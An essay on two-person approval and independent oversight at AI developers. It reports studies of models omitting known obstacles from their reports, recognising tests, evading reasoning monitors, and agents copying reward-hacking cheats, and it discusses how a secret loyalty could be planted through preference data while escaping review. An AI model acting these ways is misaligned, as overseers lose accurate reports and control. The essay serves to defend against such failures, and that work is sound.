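OpenAI had paused work before. In early August, when it could not rule out that the first Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused some work on models while preparing to go public. These decisions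 count against the claim that commercial goals always prevail at OpenAI.

It is not publicly known who made the September decision. Jain explained it but did not necessarily make it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as a seemingly unilateral decision by the company and names no person or committee. Under the safety framework OpenAI published in 2025, leadership makes decisions with advice from staff.

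The answer matters because the same announcement could have followed from very different events. Jain's team might have refused a model that Altman wanted to release, and he might have accepted the refusal. That would be the best public evidence so far that approval can restrain leadership at an AI developer. Or Altman might have read the test results and decided against the release himself, without anyone having to refuse him. He had reasons to be cautious after the Hugging Face breach, regardless of what any approver said.

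Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, since competitors have strong incentives to release models that OpenAI would hold back. A company that sets its own release standard also judges when its next model meets it. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with its next Astra model on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

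Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra stood, but a successor with some of the same kinds of problems came out soon afterwards.

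### Four ways approval failed

The incidents fall into four groups, which call for different remedies.

| What went wrong | Cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bypassed the approval step | xAI's May 2025 prompt edit; Microsoft's test in India | Admissions by xAI and Microsoft |
| Nobody consulted the approver | xAI's February 2025 prompt edit; allegedly, two of the additions to GPT-4 | Babuschkin's statement; Hagey's reporting |
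| Decision-makers overruled a warning | The April 2025 GPT-4o update; monitoring of OpenAI's tests; Meta's AI companions | OpenAI's admission; emails and employees' accounts; court documents that Meta says the state cherry-picked |
| The approvers shared the authors' goal | Meta's chatbot rules; possibly Grok's July 2025 prompt | A document that Meta confirmed; the shared goal is an inference |

Software can prevent most of the failures in the first two rows. If a server loads a prompt only when a second person's approval is on record, neither a well-meaning employee nor an intruder can deploy a prompt alone. Someone with the authority to change the server's rules still could.

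Technical enforcement would not have helped in the third row's case, because the people who overruled the warnings had the authority to decide. The employees who gave the warnings needed a veto, or a route to someone who did not share the deadline, since a third or fourth worried colleague could have been overruled too.

The problem in the fourth row is the hardest to fix, since every approver on the payroll gains something when the product succeeds. But staff do not all have the same goals. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarizes *Axios* reporting, based on more than 20 interviews, that ordinary researchers and executives at the two companies are divided over how fast to develop AI and whether people can keep control of it. A developer that wanted approvers with different goals could find some among its own researchers,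 though they would need protection from the executives they disagreed with.

The table cannot show which failure is most common. Companies admit to bypasses fairly readily, perhaps because a rogue employee is less embarrassing than a bad decision by management. Overruled warnings become public mainly through leaks and lawsuits. Successful refusals seldom become public, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case may be known only because *The Wall Street Journal* found out about it.

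### No public case of an ordered secret loyalty

There is no public case of an executive at an AI developer ordering staff to train a secret loyalty into a model. The February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt comes closest in content, since it protected Musk from criticism and users weren't told about it. But it was an instruction that users could extract, xAI says an employee acted alone, and Musk's critics have produced no evidence to contradict that.

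How reassuring this is depends on how likely such an order would be to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 5% suspicion that it has happened at one of these companies. If an order would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of any report should reduce the suspicion to about 0.5%. If the chance was only 10%, the suspicion should fall only to about 4.5%.

Information often leaks from these companies. Emails to executives, records of Zuckerberg's views and an account of Altman's private conversation with Murati have all become public, sometimes years later. An order that several engineers understood could leak too. But the 300 preference examples might involve only an engineer and an approver, and perhaps neither would know their purpose. The tests that would reveal the result are also weak, as Banerjee and Aarne and the ICML paper point out.

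Executives may also have had little to gain from such an order so far, if Banerjee is right that attackers will wait for more capable AI. A clean record from 2023 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what leaders would do with more capable models. Users caught the changes to Grok quickly in that period because they could read its prompt or see that its answers were bizarre. A competent saboteur who altered the training data would leave the prompt unchanged and avoid causing bizarre answers.

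## When the second approver is an AI model

The approvers in these cases were people, but at some developers AI models now write most of the code and review much of it. Montoro reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, so the figure might count lines or whole edits. Claude also helps to produce training data, run safety audits and review code. An agent could therefore write the 300 preference examples, and a copy of the same model could review them.

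### Assistant or replacement

OpenAI has used AI review both to assist human reviewers and to replace them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer, built on the company's coding model Codex, that automatically reads every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Code authors make changes in response to about 53% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues say the tool supports careful judgment but does not replace it, and warn that teams could start treating a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety.

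One OpenAI team made human review optional. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal product for which Codex wrote about a million lines of code in five months, directed by three engineers and later seven. Codex checks its own work, requests reviews from other agents, revises until they all approve, and often merges the result itself. Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort in this setting and waiting causes significant delay, but warns against assuming that the approach would work elsewhere without similar investment. A secret loyalty would be hard to correct, because nobody may notice it and removing it could require retraining the model.

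Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The essay also says engineers direct and review Claude's code instead of typing it. An engineer who told an agent what to write is effectively the author of the change, so if that engineer's review counts as the second approval, one person can put a change through alone. A two-person rule for agents' work therefore needs an approver who did not instruct the agent.

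### Who controls the reviewing model

A model has no salary or promotion to lose, so P in the earlier inequality, what an approver loses by refusing, is close to zero. But independence also depends on whether the people under review can influence the approver's judgment. A manager can pressure a human approver, but whoever controls a model can change its judgment directly.

| What someone controls | What they could do | Nearest equivalent with a human approver |
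|---|---|---|
| Training | Make the model less likely to notice or refuse certain changes | Choosing an approver who shares the author's views |
| Instructions | Tell the model that odd examples are intended | A manager's reassuring explanation |
| Configuration | Limit what the model sees or how readily it objects | Cutting an auditor's access and budget |
| Replacement | Switch to a model that consents | Reassigning the approver |

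Replacing an AI approver is easier to disguise than replacing a human one, because switching to a new version looks like a routine upgrade and leaves no former employee who might talk about it.

An AI reviewer's configuration can matter even when everyone means well. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some problems to reduce false alarms, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit outweighs the expected burden of checking it and of a false alarm. For changes that could plant a loyalty, the reviewer should comment even when it is far less likely to be right. If checking a comment takes one hour, a false alarm wastes another, and catching a planted loyalty saves the equivalent of 10,000 hours, a comment is worthwhile even if it has only about a one in 5,000 chance of being right.

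Teams can also adjust OpenAI's reviewer through an instruction file in the repository. If the author of a change can edit that file, the author is partly instructing the approver. A company could prevent this by treating the file like an approver list and requiring someone outside the team to approve edits to it.

To reach something like ISO's I3 level, a separate department would have to hold all four kinds of control. That is difficult when a developer uses its own model, because the post-training team whose changes need review also helps train the model that reviews them.

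### Copies of the same model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Extra copies of a model add little protection against a flaw they all share. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught known bugs more often in human-written code than in code from Codex. Authors acted on 53% of its comments on human-written changes, compared with 46% on changes that Codex wrote. The researchers regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. The bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find, but shared blind spots would produce the same pattern.

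A model may also rate its own work too highly. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models including GPT-4 scored their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. Training a model to recognize its own writing increased the bias. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models also favored answers from other models that made similar mistakes, even after accounting for accuracy.

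Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right, but sometimes still preferred them when they were wrong. These studies used older models and mostly tested written answers, so they offer only limited evidence about how a current model would review preference examples written by a copy of itself.

### Rejected cheats that still spread

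An AI reviewer can block a bad change without stopping other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code that faked the expected answer, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

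In one experiment, an AI reviewer that decided which submissions to accept approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats remained in the team's shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated anyway. Vaid offers two explanations for copying: an "accepted" label acts as permission, and the record contains a working method. Agents can still copy the method from a rejected cheat.

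Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating to 12% after three rounds. Without them, it would have reached 30%.

Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. An approver who accepts a change and escalates it later may therefore be too late to stop other agents from treating it as a precedent. Developers should keep refused changes for auditors but could hide them from agents that write new changes. Vaid proposes testing whether removing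 rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a planted first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a different setting. Because a model may behave differently in another setting, a developer would have to test its own reviewers and authors together.

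### A reviewer for every part, but not for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

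The teams' software missed more cases than the single agents' software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share it caught was 59 percentage points lower. For two less capable models, the difference was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, so a more capable model did not consistently make teams safer or less safe.

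Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

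They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete sepsis software less often, noticed harm less often, and tried to fix it less often when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

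The 300 preference examples pose a similar problem, because the harm comes from their combined effect. Ten AI reviewers could each check 30 examples properly and all miss the tilt. At least one reviewer must be responsible for assessing what a model would learn from the whole batch, and have the authority to block the batch.

The safety lead in the software tasks got its authority from the manager, so those tasks don't show what would happen if the manager wanted the harmful result. A third set of tasks, which comes closer to testing this, had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, including some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or make predatory loans. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had explicit authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, this raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent. Another Claude model did the scoring,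 and most of the newer models had smaller gaps to begin with. The result is still useful evidence that an AI reviewer outside the reporting line can help, at least when nobody tries to take its authority away.

### Fewer people who could refuse or disclose

At a real company, the chief executive could take that authority away, and there might be few employees left to object. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, which limits what a leader can do. An AI workforce that obeys one person removes that limit. A chief executive could then use AI staff to plant the kind of self-perpetuating loyalty that Banerjee fears, without any other person knowing.

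This could happen without anyone planning it in advance. Forethought imagines a developer that trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some employees ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The AI engineers would then carry out unethical but legal orders, which could include an order to insert a secret loyalty.

Losing people who might disclose wrongdoing could matter more than losing people who might refuse to go along with it, because in the corporate scandals, witnesses did more to expose or punish the wrongdoing than people who refused. Using the earlier figures, cutting the number of people who know about a change from ten to two lowers the chance of disclosure from 40% to 10%.

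A manager's influence on an approver can be easier to trace when the approver is an AI agent. A manager can ask an engineer for a favor in person, but usually has to give an agent written instructions, which the system can save. Those records are useful only if the manager can't delete them and someone else has a reason to read them.

### Models that refuse their own developer

If models replace the people who might refuse, developers could train the models to refuse instead. Forethought recommends rules under which AI systems that do AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that accepting human oversight does not mean "blind obedience, including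 towards Anthropic". They argue, much as Forethought does, that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and that Claude's refusal could preserve some of that check.

A reviewer with this disposition might refuse an order that a frightened employee would carry out, but it would first have to recognize the order as illegitimate. If the head of post-training submits 300 harmless-looking examples with a plausible explanation, the model may have no more reason to object than a person would. It also cannot ask a colleague where the examples came from unless the company gives it a way to.

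The harder problem is that leadership writes the model's rules and controls its training. Askell and colleagues expect to revise Claude's constitution in important ways. They wrote it for general-use Claude models and say some specialized models don't fully fit it. A developer could therefore publish a description of how its products should behave while using a more obedient model for internal research or review. Leaders might also have access to versions without the usual refusals, which is why Forethought wants controls on such models that even senior executives cannot bypass.

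Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, and to put this above its broader ethical judgment. This makes sense because training could give a model harmful values, which people would need to be able to fix. But Claude may then refuse a task while it should not resist retraining that would make a later version accept it. In terms of the three conditions for approval, training can make a model willing to refuse, but people still have to uphold the refusal.

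The disposition is still worth having because a lone engineer can't easily change it, and retraining the model takes work that could leave a record. Independent testers could also give the model fake orders from the company's chief executive and see which ones it refuses. They would need to test the versions the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

### Using another developer's model

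If the AI reviewer came from another developer, the chief executive would not control its training. It would also be unlikely to share a secret loyalty with the company's own model, because someone would have to plant that loyalty in both, and one person is unlikely to gain access to two developers. If each company's reviewer independently had a 5% chance of being loyal to the same person, the chance that both were compromised would be only 0.25%. But even a 1% chance that a single government had infiltrated both companies would be four times as large.

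The argument is also weaker for flaws that nobody planted. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so reviewer models from two companies might miss the same poisoned examples. And if one developer gets far ahead of its competitors, their models may not be capable enough to review its changes.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle, because training data and reward configurations are among a developer's most valuable secrets and few companies would want to send them to a competitor's servers. A developer could limit the exposure by sending only the most sensitive changes, such as the 300 examples.

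The developer could instead download an open-weight model from another company and run it on its own computers. This would keep the data private, but the developer could then retrain the reviewer and control its instructions and configuration. Someone outside the post-training team would have to check that the weights still matched the published version and that nobody had changed the instructions. Either way, the chief executive could still decide when to consult the outside model, what to show it and whether to accept its refusal.

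## Approvers, examiners and reporting routes outside the chain of command

A check on a chief executive is weak if the chief executive can dismantle it. Its strength therefore depends on who appoints and removes the reviewers and who can alter the arrangement. It also depends on what the reviewers can see, including whether they see individual changes or only finished models, and on whether they can stop a change or only report it.

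### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts and receives reports of noncompliance. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Anyone who holds both jobs may have to judge models that their own research helped to produce, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

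Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They share the decision afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members own no shares in the company. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much the same risk anyway.

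Usually, then, two people decide, and one of them is the chief executive. The policy doesn't specify whom the officer reports to. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the officer is in much the same position as the teammate who has to refuse the head of post-training.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in that organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The policy also warns against choosing teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

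Outside review is required only if the Trust requests it or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that point. ISO requires independent review of hazard analysis, which guards against this kind of self-classification.

Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and updates the board on the reports every quarter. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

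The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Insiders up to the chief executive

Anthropic has also planned controls on what individual insiders can do. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding list of security plans from October 2024. The list included mandatory review of production code and multi-party authorization, so that nobody would have standing high-level access to model weights. In May 2025, the company activated ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and reported that it required two-party authorization for access to the weights.

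That rule mainly prevents theft. An engineer who submits 300 preference examples will change the weights through the training run, without needing to open them.

Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The standard still covered only insiders without access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using unguarded models, so the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. This argument is reasonable for weapons but not for secret loyalties, because a single insider may be enough to plant one.

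Anthropic's current policy also covers powerful insiders, in a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not do much more catastrophic harm. It expects this to require controls that stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around an internal usage policy, the rules for how staff may use the company's models. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, so the passage does not bind its own CEO.

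Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan is more relevant to the 300 examples. The company would keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by insiders and for training data that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. This system would monitor work without approving it, and its value against leadership would depend on who received an alert about the chief executive. Anthropic also treats the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not firm commitments.

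Change review is now part of Anthropic's public case for safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also lists reviews of pull requests (proposed edits to a repository) among the measures that can block harmful actions inside the company. An outside reviewer of the report therefore has good reason to ask how those reviews work.

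### Safety committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became an oversight committee of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Under agreements with state attorneys general made as part of the restructuring, the committee can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

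On paper, this is the strongest check on leadership at any of the three developers, because people who do not work for the chief executive can refuse. Their independence is limited because the Foundation's board, which included Altman after the restructuring, chooses them. The committee also depends on what staff tell it, and would see a batch of preference examples only if someone decided to submit it. It is not known whether the committee played any part in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

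Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its February 2025 safety framework, when a model reached a warning level for a dangerous capability, Google sent its response plan to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Their members are senior people from several parts of the company, so they could probably stop a reckless team. But the members all ultimately report to Google's chief executive, and management can change the councils.

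### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

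Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started. The six METR employees have workspace and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had less freedom earlier in the year, when participating developers approved which non-public information it could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

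Altman also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that the arrangement appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can examine a few models, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the Safety and Security Committee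 gets the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee, so the directors have a source of information that executives do not write.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert human control and examine whether training encourages it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will see relevant training data, intermediate versions of models, and records of interventions in training. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

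The confirmation rule could matter a great deal if leadership ordered a change. The only evidence that leadership ordered the 300 examples might be what the engineer told an assessor over lunch. OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal workings, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Few auditors could keep a client that had offered to buy them, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

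EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed one of these projects by early December, possibly so far that Apollo would be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

None of these assessors can stop a change, but they could deter approvers from passing bad ones, though only if they examined enough changes. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training data each week and six assessors can examine 20 each, so any one change has a 12% chance of being examined. If the assessors recognize 60% of the bad changes they examine, an approver's chance of exposure rises from 5% to 12%. That is still below the 21% at which the approver in the earlier example would refuse a manager. If the assessors instead chose their 120 changes from the 250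 most sensitive, the chance of exposure for those would be 32%.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's published reviews show what outsiders can learn and say. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which gave them only the internal version of the August report and allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

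Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

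METR published this review even though Anthropic held a veto, which is encouraging. But Anthropic had strong reasons not to use the veto, since blocking a critical review days after announcing new openness would have looked terrible. A company under more pressure, or facing a more damaging finding, might decide differently.

METR published two more assessments on November 5, based on much greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement shows how much room for judgment a company has when it applies its own thresholds.

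The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR, so METR's own independence matters more.

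Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

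The hardest of these objections to answer is that Anthropic could expel METR, much as a manager can reassign an awkward approver. But expelling METR would make headlines, and Anthropic would probably lose much of the credibility it hoped to gain, whereas hardly anyone notices when an engineer stops reviewing a colleague's data.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is much less of a problem for change approval. An assessor with access to the logs could check whether two people approved a file, whether they had the same manager and whether anyone switched off the approval rule.

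METR's reviews covered misaligned models and automated research, so we can't learn from them whether an approver at Anthropic would refuse the chief executive. An embedded team could find out more, for example by comparing how often approvers reject changes from executives' staff and from everyone else.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance and how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification by insiders or outsiders. The law does not require a second person to approve a change, and the rule on weights would not apply to a change ordered by the chief executive if that order counted as authorization, which it might.

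Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that found a secret loyalty in a model before it did any harm might have nothing to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours, but neither deadline helps an approver who has to decide on a change the same day.

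SB 53's whistleblower rules require a large developer to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. This exception deals with complaints about a chief executive more directly than Anthropic's policy does.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A teammate who approves preference examples may not qualify. The disclosure must also concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that quietly favors its maker's political allies might not meet that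 definition.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. It comes closest to what an approver needs because it covers the refusal itself, but it does not protect an approver who refuses a lawful order.

A developer could voluntarily close part of this gap by requiring, in its published framework, that someone from another reporting line approve all post-training data. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. A chief executive who bypassed the approver would therefore expose the company to a penalty, and the approver could cite a legal rule. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53, so the promises in that policy are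 not automatically enforceable in this way.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. Auditors could sample approval records if the scope of the audit included them. How much that would achieve depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what else the auditor may sell to the same client. Congress had to settle the same questions for accountants after Enron. If developers are free to choose among competing firms, they could look for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did.

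The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its measures against insider threats include checking training data for signs of tampering. This is the most direct reference in any of these texts to a problem like the 300 examples, but the code lets each company decide who does the checking. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. As in California, the protection does not cover reports of a change that is unwelcome but legal.

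### An approver from another reporting line

A developer could require an approver from another reporting line for a short list of sensitive changes: those to preference data, reward configurations, system prompts and the approval rules themselves. A committee of the board would appoint these approvers, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. The approvers, not the authors, would decide which changes were sensitive enough to need their approval.

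By the earlier figures, replacing one of two teammates with an outsider raised the share of ordered changes the pair blocked from 23% to 44%, assuming the outsider noticed only 40% of bad changes. If the outsider were a full-time approver who learned to notice 60%, as a teammate does, the pair would block about 60% of ordered changes. This assumes that the board's protection keeps full-time approvers as willing to refuse the chief executive as they would be to refuse another department's manager.

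The staffing requirement is moderate when reviews are short. If a company makes 50 sensitive changes a day and each takes half an hour to review, it needs just over three full-time approvers, plus cover for nights and holidays. But examining training data carefully could easily take a day per change, and then the same company would need 50 approvers. It would have to review far fewer changes or rely on AI to pick out the batches that a person should examine.

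Finding suitable approvers is probably harder than paying them. Most people who understand frontier post-training already work at an AI developer and own shares in one. A company could recruit from universities or nonprofit evaluators, but techniques change quickly, and an approver who spends three years only reviewing other people's work may fall behind.

If a live system prompt is causing harm, waiting for an outside approver can also prolong that harm. The company can avoid this by letting engineers restore any previously approved version without fresh approval, and requiring approval only for new text.

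### Notices, published prompts and protected jobs

Emergency overrides need a different check because break-glass access exists so that nobody has to wait. Besides alerting a security team, as Google's system does, an AI developer's software could notify a board committee, which the person using the override does not control. If the company had 200 overrides a year, checking them at an hour each would take one person about five weeks. Directors serve part-time and would soon ignore that many alerts, so the committee would need its own employee to investigate them.

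The system should send the notice automatically, and it should also notify directors if anyone switches these notices off. Directors would still hear about a change only after it had taken effect, which would be too late if people had already downloaded the model weights.

Developers can publish system prompts so that a much larger audience can review them. Publishing Grok's helped users see what had changed in July 2025. Readers need no scarce expertise or access agreement to check a published prompt. Users still need a way to confirm that the published text is the one in use, and an embedded assessor could check this regularly. Publication also gives people who want to misuse the model a clearer view of its instructions, though determined users often extract them anyway.

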